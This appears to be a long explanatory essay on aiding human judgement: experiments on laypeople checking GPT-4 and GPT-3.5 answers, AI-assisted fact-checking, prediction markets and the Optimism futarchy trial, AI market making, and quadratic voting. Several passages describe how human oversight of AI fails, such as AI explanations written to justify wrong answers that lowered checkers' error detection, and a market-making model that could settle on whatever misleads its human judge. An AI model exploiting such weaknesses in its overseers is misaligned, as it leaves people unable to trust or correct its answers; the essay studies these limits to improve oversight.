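The best-supported explanation is that many of the suggested questions were poor. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 28 of 72 (39%) likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. The share was 56% for surgery and 22% for Lojban. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the average was only 55%. The researchers did not test whether better questions would have raised accuracy.

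Their other explanations are conjecture. The researchers suggest that the guidance added to participants' cognitive load, and that some people followed it mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer. A few written comments fit this, including one from a participant who researched each suggestion to see whether the result agreed with the AI. But the experiment did not measure cognitive load or vary the number of suggestions. They also suspect the topics were too specialised for laypeople to master in 20 minutes. Second-wave participants could take longer, but few did.

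Researchers could test the first two explanations by giving some participants only the suggestions that experts approved and others the full list. If the shorter list helped, a third group given six good suggestions could show whether the benefit came from better suggestions or from fewer of them.

### Seeing arguments for both answers

The guidance experiment followed a preliminary one in which 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They could chat with it freely but could not search the web. Half of them first read arguments it had written for both possible answers, in effect a debate with one turn per side.

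Each person answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly below its 75%. People who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from either figure. In an exploratory comparison, the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had originally answered wrong.

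Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found that 40 people had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. In 20 cases the model had simply given the correct answer during the conversation. Six people had learned nothing useful, and four seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Anyone looking only at the success rate would have counted all of these as successful oversight.

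### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The preliminary experiment was partly a response to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which reported more encouraging results. Participants working alone and an Anthropic model working alone both scored 57.2% on MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions. Participants who could chat with the model scored 75.4%. They thought techniques such as cross-examining the model had helped.

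A much simpler strategy would produce almost the same score. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. If this person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to the others, the expected score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%.

The person scores higher than either they or the model would alone, without checking any claims. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. If the model were right on only half of the questions they don't know, the score would be about 71.5%.

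Recchia and colleagues found some evidence of this strategy in the original transcripts. On MMLU, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A later run with a stronger model showed the same pattern. But hard questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the transcripts do not prove that people were deferring.

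In the other half of the study by Bowman and colleagues, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so they could not already know the answers. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model. The model scored 59.2% by itself, so deference cannot explain the participants' score with it. Some checked the model by asking it for quotations and then looking for these in the story.

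The two explanations have different implications for oversight. If m is the model's accuracy, deference adds k(1 − m) to the model's score, or 18 points in the MMLU example. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would add only two points, and fewer if the model's remaining errors were on questions the person could not answer either. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after every question, which could have taught participants how far to trust the model. For each task, they excluded one of five participants, who without help had far outscored the others and the model.

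### How far the results apply

GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, which could probably write better research questions. But the more accurate a model is, the harder it is for people to improve on its answers by checking them. In an experiment described in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. On two-choice questions, a checker with these rates would raise an AI's accuracy from 75% to 78.5%, but would lower a more accurate AI's from 95% to 87.7%.

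These figures also suggest that replacing laypeople with experts would not remove the problem, though experts in law or surgery would surely have done better on Recchia and colleagues' questions. Two-choice questions probably make checking look easier than it is, because anyone who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one, while someone who finds a mistake in a legal memo still has to correct it.

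Recchia and colleagues tested only simple aids and say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). For example, debates with several turns did help the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study.

### Help that improves checking

Later experiments suggest that people check answers better when an AI shows them evidence than when it argues for a conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and a third had an AI explanation of why the answer was right.

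| Help | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Judging from the averages, people caught about 81% of wrong answers with the passages, 74% with the full article and only 40% with the explanation. The explanations were especially misleading because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. However, people who used the passages also rejected more correct answers.

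*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a study at Google DeepMind. People checked sentences written by Google's Gemini, and the researchers compared nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

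The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Using people's majority verdicts for the 280 uncertain ones raised this to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people had the quoted evidence. Some of the extra gain with evidence may have come from practice, because those ratings came later. In a further round, more experienced raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and the evidence no longer helped them. They did worse when shown the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score than when given no help.

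A verdict can still be useful if the person can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements, using files that averaged about 55 pages. An AI assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting quotations and tables. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, with the largest gains on requirements that involved a lot of searching. The assistant took them to the relevant page, and they had the training to understand what they found. Recchia and colleagues' participants had only a list of things to search for, in subjects most of them had never studied.

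## Prediction markets and the Optimism futarchy trial

### Paying for an honest probability

A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to work through difficult material. Forecasts are harder to reward, because someone who puts the chance of rain at 80% isn't wrong if the day stays dry. A scoring rule addresses this by calculating a score from the stated probability and the outcome. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't.

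Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. Reporting 60% gives 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.80. In general, someone whose real belief is p expects to score

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. The rule is therefore incentive compatible, meaning a participant who understands it does best by reporting truthfully. But the penalty is the square of the error, so it is only 0.01 for a report ten percentage points off.

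If the score is paid in money, a cautious person may still report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because that narrows the gap between the good payout and the bad one. Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to remove this incentive. It turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report their true belief, however much they dislike risk.

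In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule on students, using a task with a clear right answer. The screen showed a red urn and a blue urn and gave the chance, such as 8 in 10, that the computer had picked the red one. The first task in each of ten rounds was to report that chance, for a possible prize of $8. The researchers told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group could also see, for any report they considered, their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group had a calculator that combined the two chances, and a third had neither. Each group had about 60 people.

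| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and the extra ones leaned towards 50%. A student with an 80% chance of red could see that reporting 70% instead of 80% lowered the chance of the prize from 96% to 91% if the urn was red, but raised it from 36% to 51% if it was blue. The gain looks much larger than the loss, but red is four times as likely, so the truthful report still gives a better chance of the prize, by one percentage point. One student stayed at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

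Danz and colleagues compared the groups and attributed about 38% of the false reports in the first row of the last column to the task itself, 25% to trouble combining the two chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. In the calculator group, students who did better on a test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports, so the calculator may have helped these students most, though they needed it least.

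Students who saw no figures reported more truthfully than those who saw the chances of winning, even though fewer of them said they understood how their pay worked (72% against 80%). A rule that is incentive compatible in theory can fail in practice this way because the proof assumes that people combine the chances correctly and care only about the total. People who ignore the rule just answer the question, while those who half understand it see an opportunity to hedge.

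The bias also appeared when students had to work out an answer, where incentives might do more good than when they only have to repeat a number from the screen. When students revised their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, they answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of uncertain cases if they saw the incentive figures, and in 2.9% if they did not. The bias can also change a study's conclusions. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment on competition without showing the figures, men were more confident than women, which helped explain why more men entered a tournament. With the figures on the screen, the difference in reported confidence disappeared. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under another payment method.

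### From prices to decisions

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has an 80% chance can expect to make 20 cents by buying at 60 cents. Such purchases push the price up, while sales by people who think it is too high push it down. Observers read the final price as a probability. Traders don't have to state a probability themselves, but they have to work out which contracts are mispriced and how much to stake, which is more complicated.

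In a conditional market, trades count only if a specified event happens, and otherwise everybody gets their money back. Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, gives the example of moving troops. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and a war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20%. Another pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and a government could compare the two probabilities.

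Hanson, an economist, proposed making such comparisons binding and called the system futarchy. People vote on a measure of success, conditional markets forecast that measure under each policy, and the organisation adopts the policy with the best forecast. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014) give the example of an aid organisation that funds the projects with the largest forecast reduction in deaths. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a plan to choose research projects this way for a programme called MARS. Its organisers could not find one good measure of research, so they planned to average the forecasts for several yes-or-no outcomes.

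Simulations provide little evidence about whether people can use such a system. In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina compared a research-funding group's past decisions with what futarchy would have chosen and found complete agreement. But they estimated the value of each option themselves, knowing what the group had decided, and nobody traded. In 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a family of connected blockchains called the Superchain, held a trial with live traders.

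### How the Optimism trial worked

The trial gave grants of 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token, to five projects from a list of 22. Forecasters predicted how much the "total value locked" of each project on the list would rise if it received a grant. Total value locked is the dollar value of the assets users have deposited in a project's software, and only deposits on the main Superchain networks counted. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* defines the outcome as the difference between the seven-day average ending on 20 March and the one ending on 12 June. Optimism's Grants Council, the committee that normally awards such grants, separately chose five projects from the same list.

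Anyone with accounts on the messaging service Telegram and the social network Farcaster could sign up by supplying some other identifying information. Optimism gave them play money to trade with, so nobody could lose real funds, and offered real OP to the best forecasters. Newcomers started with 50 play tokens, while people with a record in Optimism's governance, such as elected delegates and council members, received more. Traders with more knowledge or conviction can stake more in a real-money market, and Optimism used reputation as a substitute.

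To make a trade, a forecaster opened a project's page on a site run by the company Butter and looked at the market's current estimate. They bought UP tokens if it seemed too low or DOWN tokens if it seemed too high, and had to approve the transactions in their cryptocurrency wallet. According to feedback on Optimism's forum, interacting with a single project took six approvals, so trading on all 22 might have needed 132. The average price over the 24 hours up to noon on 20 March decided which projects won.

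A forecaster who mastered all this still had to decide what to aim for. Before the trial, the participant joanbp pointed out in *Futarchy experiment* that a trade could help a project win a grant, which worked best if other people traded the same way, or earn its owner a reward, which worked best if other people were wrong. An organiser agreed. Earlier in the discussion, the same organiser had argued that the further prices drifted from reality, the more others would gain from correcting them.

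### Who took part and what confused them

The trial had 430 forecasters after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, nearly ten for every forecaster who remained. People had an incentive to create false accounts because each one came with free tokens. Removing this many accounts can also distort who takes part. If only 5% of the removed accounts belonged to real people, the filter excluded about 200 people, almost half as many as it kept.

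Of the 430 forecasters, 88.6% were new to Optimism's governance. Optimism had expected its existing community to participate at higher rates because its members had more tokens and background knowledge. The forecasters made 5,898 trades, an average of about 14 each and 268 per project. The sign-up figures don't measure how many people gave up because they had no Farcaster account or did not understand the question, and most of the public would have stayed away anyway for lack of interest in a blockchain's deposits.

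Forum posts show more clearly how difficult the procedure was. One participant had bet only on DOWN and knew that no project had yet reached its forecast, but the leaderboard showed a 46% loss. Someone who worked on the leaderboard explained that it still used the prices at the end of trading instead of actual deposits, and that an update had temporarily reset it to older data. The participant suspected that many people had traded without understanding their bets. Another participant found it strange to have a separate allowance for each project, because it made tokens feel abundant and removed the need to choose between projects.

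Even the organisers got the scoring wrong at first. They ranked forecasters by a formula that gave 25% of the weight to the number of tokens gained and 75% to the percentage gain. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) explains that their script read a gain of 790% as 7.9, and that they had to correct the rankings after announcing them.

The published results also allow a rough test of whether reputation was a good guide to skill. Dividing each winner's gain in tokens by the percentage gain gives the starting balance. The top three all started with the basic 50 tokens, but seven of the 30 winners were established members who started with more, about twice their share of all forecasters. The test is rough because the formula gave people with large balances some advantage, and because nearly every forecast was far too high, so people could have won by betting on DOWN everywhere without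 knowing which projects were better.

### Forecasts and grants

The table shows every project that reached the top five on either list.

| Project | Market's rank | Forecast increase | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59m | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48m | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47m | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44m | below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2m | below 10 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7m | 1 |
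| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8m | 5 |
| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4m | 4 |

The market's five choices had a combined forecast increase of about $239 million. A member of the Grants Council put the actual increase at about $31 million, so the forecast was nearly eight times the result. Forecasters were even more optimistic than the projects themselves were. Optimism suggests several reasons: forecasters using play money lost nothing by inflating their predictions, some people traded to influence the grants, and a starting value of 50 million anchored the prices. The top ten forecasts were all between $37 million and $59 million, which fits the last explanation.

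Futarchy only needs to rank projects correctly, so overestimating every project equally would not matter. The market did better at ranking. The three projects that only the market chose grew by about $32.5 million more in total than the three that only the council chose. Almost all of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but it also picked the worst performer among those either side chose. Optimism cautiously concludes that futarchy did at least as well as the council. Because only three choices differed on each side, the result could easily be luck.

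The council member also called the comparison unfair. The council normally examines detailed grant plans, but this time it had little more than a list of names, and some voting slots were left blank. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual process. The member suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead, which would at least have shown whether the forecasters knew anything useful.

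Rocket Pool is the clearest case of a shared misunderstanding. The market ranked it first and the council ranked it second, yet its Superchain deposits stayed at zero. Rocket Pool was trying to get people to use its token, rETH, on the Superchain, but the official measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool's own software. Optimism acknowledges some confusion about this. Traders who thought rETH counted would have had no reason to correct one another, and the council's agreement made the choice look safer than it was.

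The forecasts also didn't show how much of a project's growth the grant would cause, which a grant-maker needs to know. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million with a grant and $39 million without it, while another would grow by $10 million with a grant and not at all without it. The first project would have the higher forecast, although the grant would add only $1 million to its growth and $10 million to the second project's. One participant described betting on each project as a whole instead of on what it would do with the money, and worried that this favoured mature projects that needed a grant least. Hanson's example of the troops avoids the problem by comparing forecasts with and without the decision.

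### When conditional prices mislead skilled traders

Better instructions and real money would not remove every problem. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices can mislead even when all the traders know what they are doing. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contracts have the higher price and cancel the other market.

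Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which kind of coin B is before the markets close. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Anyone who buys B for less than $1 can therefore make money but can't lose any. When Bolton Bailey set up these markets on the forecasting site Manifold, with B's type to be revealed 24 hours before closing, the price of B rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

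In a later post, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight accepts that in Bailey's version, prices were right by the time the market closed. The organisers would flip B only if it was sure to land heads and would otherwise flip A, so the overall chance of heads would be 83.6%. Only someone who acted on earlier prices would make a mistake.

To show that the problem can last until the markets close, the same post describes a version in which there is a 1 in 30 chance each day that they close and the same chance that the truth about B comes out. The decision comes first in half of all cases. A buyer who pays x for B expects to gain 0.59 − x in those cases and 0.59(1 − x) in the others, and breaks even at about 74 cents. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the break-even price would be 62 cents, still above the 60 cents for A. The organisers could then flip a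 coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance, even though every trader had calculated correctly.

Hanson agrees that prices mislead in both versions, because new information may arrive between the trading and the decision. His remedy is to prevent that. An organisation can announce the decision time shortly beforehand, and let people with inside information trade so that prices already reflect what they know. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can add "wait" as a third option and hold new markets at each step. Making some decisions at random also works, because traders then can't count on a refund when the news is bad, but the organisation will sometimes knowingly choose the worse option.

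The Manifold newsletter defends futarchy by comparing the coin example to gerrymandering, which can distort elections without making them worthless. One of Dynomight's readers argued that the distortion shrinks as an option gets close to winning, because a buyer whose bid puts it in the lead is held to that bet. This is a fair reply if no new information will emerge before the decision, but it fails for the version with the random closing time.

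Hanson and Dynomight mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how easy the problem is to avoid. Optimism's trial avoided much of it by using the prices from the final 24 hours. A company that ran markets on whether to release an AI model while it waited for safety test results would be more exposed, because traders would know that bad results would cancel the release and refund their bets. Managers who didn't understand this would take an inflated price as a sign that the release was safe.

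### Whether a few informed traders are enough

Low turnout is a serious weakness in a public vote, but supporters of markets argue that a price can be accurate even if few people understand the subject. Suppose 10 people out of 100 know that an event has an 80% chance, and the other 90 make guesses that average 50%. The average of all 100 answers is 53%. In a market, the ten can keep buying as long as the price is below 80%, and they can expect to be rewarded for their effort with money the guessers lose.

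They need enough money to do so. If all traders bet to maximise the long-run growth of their balances, the market price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their balances. With equal balances, the price in the example would be 53%, the same as in the poll. The informed traders gain influence only if they can put in more money or build up winnings over many questions. Optimism's forecasters could do neither, because the organisers set their balances and there was only one round. Someone who knew that a forecast was eight times too high could move the price only as far as their allotted tokens allowed.

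The larger balances for established members could have made up for this if reputation had closely matched knowledge. But in a thin market, a large balance can also let one trader change the result. A participant who started with 100 tokens noticed that swapping them all from UP to DOWN could change which projects were in the top five, and hesitated to sell for that reason. Polynomial won the fifth grant with a forecast of $41.2 million, and Silo came sixth with the same figure after rounding, so one trader could plausibly have decided who received 100,000 OP. Others on the forum noted that a project's own team could easily have coordinated trades in its favour.

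Informed traders also need to expect enough profit to make trading worthwhile. The Manifold newsletter gives the example of a trader who sees a long-term conditional market priced at 50% and believes the true figure is 80%. Buying would return 60% on average if the condition is met, but only 30% if there is an even chance of cancellation. Over five years, a savings account paying 4% would return about 22% with no risk or research. With 22 projects and five grants, most conditional trades would be cancelled, so traders would have even less reason to study the weaker candidates.

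The trial is therefore good evidence that informed people will not necessarily correct a market just because it is open to everyone, but weak evidence against markets with real stakes. Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* describes a follow-up with Butter in which conditional markets decide two grants of $450,000 each. An Optimism organiser said it would use a revised question and not be limited to play money. Real stakes should discourage bots and careless optimism, but they may also drive away people who understand the projects and fear losing money in a system they don't understand. One forum member warned that taking part might also count as illegal gambling in Japan.

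Designers can protect beginners by limiting the size of trades, but this slows informed traders down. The market designer Charles Twardy describes a "safe mode" for people who might otherwise lose everything in a few large trades. Each trade spent at most about 1% of the user's cash and moved the price no more than halfway to the user's own estimate. An informed trader moving a price from 50% toward 80% would need four trades to get within two points.

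### Asking people for a probability instead

In a prediction poll, participants state a probability instead of trading. They can revise it when they like, and they receive an accuracy score once the outcome is known. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared prediction polls with markets in a forecasting tournament with more than 2,400 participants and 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned people to trade in markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score, so both groups had a reason to be accurate.

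Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the polls beat the markets when people worked in teams and the researchers combined their forecasts statistically. Their method gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good track records, and it corrected the combined forecast for being too confident or too cautious overall. The polls had the biggest advantage early in long-running questions. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

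Such a poll moves much of the procedural difficulty from the forecasters to the analysts. Participants need to understand what a probability is, and the weighting reduces the influence of people who are wrong, as a market is supposed to do by taking their money. The analysts can also correct forecasts that bunch towards 50%, like those of the students in Pittsburgh. However, the tournament doesn't show how much of the gain came from the simpler procedure, because the best polls also used teams and sophisticated statistics.

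Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found more direct evidence that trading loses information. Combining people's stated probabilities with market prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone. People evidently knew things that their trades did not reflect, perhaps because trading was confusing, they had run out of funds, or the possible profit was too small to motivate them.

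These results do not show that Optimism should have taken a poll instead, because it had no track records with which to weight newcomers, and the tournament's markets beat its unweighted polls. *Crowd Prediction Systems* also notes that the 2017 comparison used "sub-elite" forecasters, so it leaves open how the two methods compare when the crowd is selected for skill. Optimism could test how much its procedure matters by asking a random half of its forecasters to type in a dollar estimate for each project while the other half trade. If the typed estimates were more accurate, or if many more people in that group finished, the trading procedure would be a likely cause of the difference.

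### Markets made of AI models

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) applies the idea of a market to overseeing AI, but doesn't require people to trade. The proposal is a variant of debate with two AI models. One, called the market, predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. The other, called the adversary, looks for the argument that would change this prediction most.

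For example, the question might be whether a contract clause is enforceable, and the market model might first put the chance at 60%. The adversary cites a court case in the clause's favour, and the prediction rises to 85%. The adversary then points out that a higher court overturned the decision, and the prediction falls to 30%. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) explains that after a set number of rounds, a person reads all the adversary's arguments and gives a final answer. Training teaches the market model to predict that answer. A prediction that no further argument can shift should already take every argument into account, so after training, developers could use it without anyone reading the exchange. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) mentions that the design is also intended to give each model less reason to pursue long-term plans, because each aims only at the next step.

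The person in this scheme doesn't need a wallet, a budget or any knowledge of prices, but they must read the whole list of arguments, notice when a later one defeats an earlier one, and report what they then believe. This is much like judging a debate, except that one model argues both sides and may switch whenever that would have more effect. The person therefore can't keep track of which debater has been caught in a mistake, as a debate judge can.

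A stable prediction shows only that no argument the adversary can find would change this person's mind. If people answer 50% whenever they get lost, the market model will learn to predict 50% on hard questions, and developers could mistake that for evenly balanced evidence. If technical language impresses people, the prediction can settle at a high probability for the wrong answer. The market model can be perfectly accurate in both cases, because it predicts what the person will say.

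Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neither debate nor market making had yet proved itself in experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* has since implemented market making with language models as the traders, but nobody appears to have published a trial in which people gave the final answers. Researchers could start simply, by giving people the same arguments in different orders and checking whether their answers change. If people tend to believe whatever they read last, the adversary could keep moving the prediction just by repeating old arguments, and the prediction might never settle.

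## Quadratic voting and quadratic surveys

Prediction markets can reward accuracy because an outcome eventually shows who was right, but there is no outcome to check when an organisation asks people what they want. An ordinary vote shows how many people are on each side but not how much they care, so 51 people with a slight preference beat 49 with a strong one. Rating scales let people say how strongly they feel, but people can give every issue the highest rating. Quadratic voting gives each person a limited budget of credits, and each extra vote on the same issue uses more credits than the last.

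### The rule and the argument for it

Each voter gets a fixed number of credits to buy votes for or against the options. One vote on an option costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and n votes cost n². The organisers then add up the votes for each option. A quadratic survey uses the same rule to measure opinions without deciding anything.

Suppose a voter with 100 credits cares three times as much about option A as about option B. If every vote cost one credit, the voter should spend all 100 on A. So should somebody who cares only slightly more about A, and the result would not distinguish the two. Under the quadratic rule, each further vote on the same option costs more than the last (1 credit, then 3, then 5), so at some point the next credit does more good on B. If v_k is how much the voter cares about option k, and every vote is equally likely to affect the result, the best number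 of votes to buy is

x_k = v_k × √(B / Σv²),

where B is the budget and Σv² adds up the squares of the v's for all the options. Votes are therefore proportional to how much the voter cares. In the example, the voter should buy about 9.5 votes for A and 3.2 for B, or nine and three in whole votes.

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed the system for democratic politics in *Voting Squared* (2015), to protect minorities with strong interests from majorities with weak ones. Their argument depends on demanding assumptions. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, point out that the formal theory covers a single yes-or-no decision. When voters divide one budget among several decisions, the formula holds only if they believe that each extra vote adds the same amount to their chance of winning, whatever the option and however many votes they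 have already bought. A voter who expects an option to win easily has no reason to spend credits on it, however much they care.

The formula also assumes that people can buy fractions of a vote and that they know how much they care. Because everyone has the same budget, the votes show only a person's relative priorities. With 100 credits and ten issues, someone passionate about all ten and someone mildly interested in all ten would each buy three votes per issue.

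Finally, each person must vote from only one account, because splitting credits across accounts yields more votes. A person with 25 credits can cast five votes for an option from one account, or 25 votes from 25 accounts with one credit each.

### Leftover credits

Suppose a voter has 25 credits and supports two options equally. Three votes for each cost 18 credits, which leaves 7. A fourth vote for one of them costs exactly 7 more (16 − 9). A voter who wants to use the whole budget therefore ends up casting four votes for one option and three for the other, which records a preference the voter does not have.

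If such voters choose at random where to put the extra vote, their choices roughly cancel out. If they all favour whichever option comes first on the screen, 100 of them produce a result of 400 to 300, even though they support both options equally. Designers can avoid this by selling fractions of votes, so that each voter would buy 3.54 votes for each option, or by telling people that they may leave credits unspent.

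In March 2022, the Bundeskunsthalle, a German art museum, let an audience vote on three proposals for its governance and gave each voter 25 credits. In Proof in Progress' *The User Experience Problems Of Quadratic Voting*, the voting app's main developer reports that participants often got confused when they could not spend their remaining credits. They also had trouble telling credits from votes, since most people expect a ballot to give them votes directly.

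Officials can also confuse votes with points. Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a yearly government competition for public-service ideas, gives every voter 99 points. A slide in the Hackathon's *民眾平方投票說明* (2021) ("Instructions for the public quadratic vote") had the exchange backwards, with four votes for two points and nine votes for three. Anyone who believed it would have thought the system rewarded concentrating their points. The Hackathon's *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026) ("Public voting manual") gives the correct exchange rates. Both documents say that voters need not use all their points.

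### Comparison with rating scales

The largest experiment on quadratic surveys compared them with the Likert scale, on which people choose an answer from a range such as "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked 4,850 registered US voters from a market research panel about ten policy proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both in turn.

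| | Rating scale | Quadratic survey |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Proposals revised | 8% | 35% |
| Average rating of the experience | 8.5 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |

Quarfoot and colleagues call the completion rates almost identical. The three-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of about six points. The people who finished each version had similar demographics, which is reassuring. However, the researchers did not test arithmetic, and weak arithmetic seems a likelier reason for giving up on this survey than age or region. Panel members are also used to surveys and earn points for completing them, so the general public might give up more often.

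People taking the quadratic survey also watched a 90-second introductory video, which widens the time difference. With the video included, they spent more than twice as long as the others.

Answers to several questions clustered at one end of the rating scale, while votes in the quadratic survey formed something closer to a bell curve. Among people who took both surveys, 13.1% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight of the ten proposals, but only 7.2% bought three or more votes on that many. One respondent gave strong ratings to every proposal except sending troops to fight ISIS, but then bought votes on only three: the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay for women. The votes are more informative about this person's priorities than the ratings are.

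Quarfoot and colleagues also found that the average positions of strong, weak and independent Democrats moved closer together on some issues. They suggest that how divided a country looks depends partly on the survey method. However, some of this moderation comes from the budget. Casting ten votes on one proposal uses all 100 credits, so hardly anybody can take an extreme position on more than one issue, whatever they believe.

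A follow-up question gives better evidence that the votes carry extra information. It asked people which issues they wanted to know more about in order to take action. They made this request for 42.3% of the issues they gave the strongest positive rating and 42.8% of those they gave three or more positive votes. Within the second group, however, people were more likely to ask for information on issues on which they had bought more votes. The number of votes therefore showed differences in interest that the top of the rating scale did not. Ticking a box is a weak form of action, though, and the researchers did not check what people did afterward.

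The meaning of the revisions is less clear. Quarfoot and colleagues take them as a sign of thoughtfulness, since people went back to compare issues with one another. But someone who runs out of credits has to go back even if their opinion hasn't changed. The distribution of votes also has an unexpected dip at zero, and the researchers suspect that some people used leftover credits to buy single votes on issues they were neutral about. A single vote costs 1 credit, so a hundred people who do this for the same option give it as many votes as ten people who spend their entire budgets on it.

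### Sorting the options before voting

Cheng and colleagues tried to make the task easier by changing the interface. They recruited 41 people from a US college town and excluded one who had not taken the survey seriously because they thought the experiment was fake. The other 40 watched a video about the quadratic rule and took a quiz, with help from a researcher until they answered correctly. Each then voted alone on how to divide support among social causes, using a large monitor that showed all the options at once.

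Half of the participants had six options and half had 24. Within each half, ten people used a plain list in random order. The other ten first saw the options one at a time and marked whether they leaned positive, neutral or negative on each. The options were then grouped by these answers for the vote, and people could drag them into a different order.

Afterwards everyone completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that combines six ratings, such as mental demand and frustration, into a workload score from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded every click and interviewed each participant. They noted when people's accounts suggested satisficing, such as describing the result as good enough or putting credits on an option because they were left over.

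| Screen and number of options | Average workload | Average time | People who described satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 6 | 43.2 | 2.3 minutes | 6 of 10 |
| Sorting, 6 | 35.4 | 3.0 minutes | 0 of 10 |
| Plain, 24 | 34.6 | 7.5 minutes | 5 of 10 |
| Sorting, 24 | 42.0 | 11.9 minutes | 3 of 10 |

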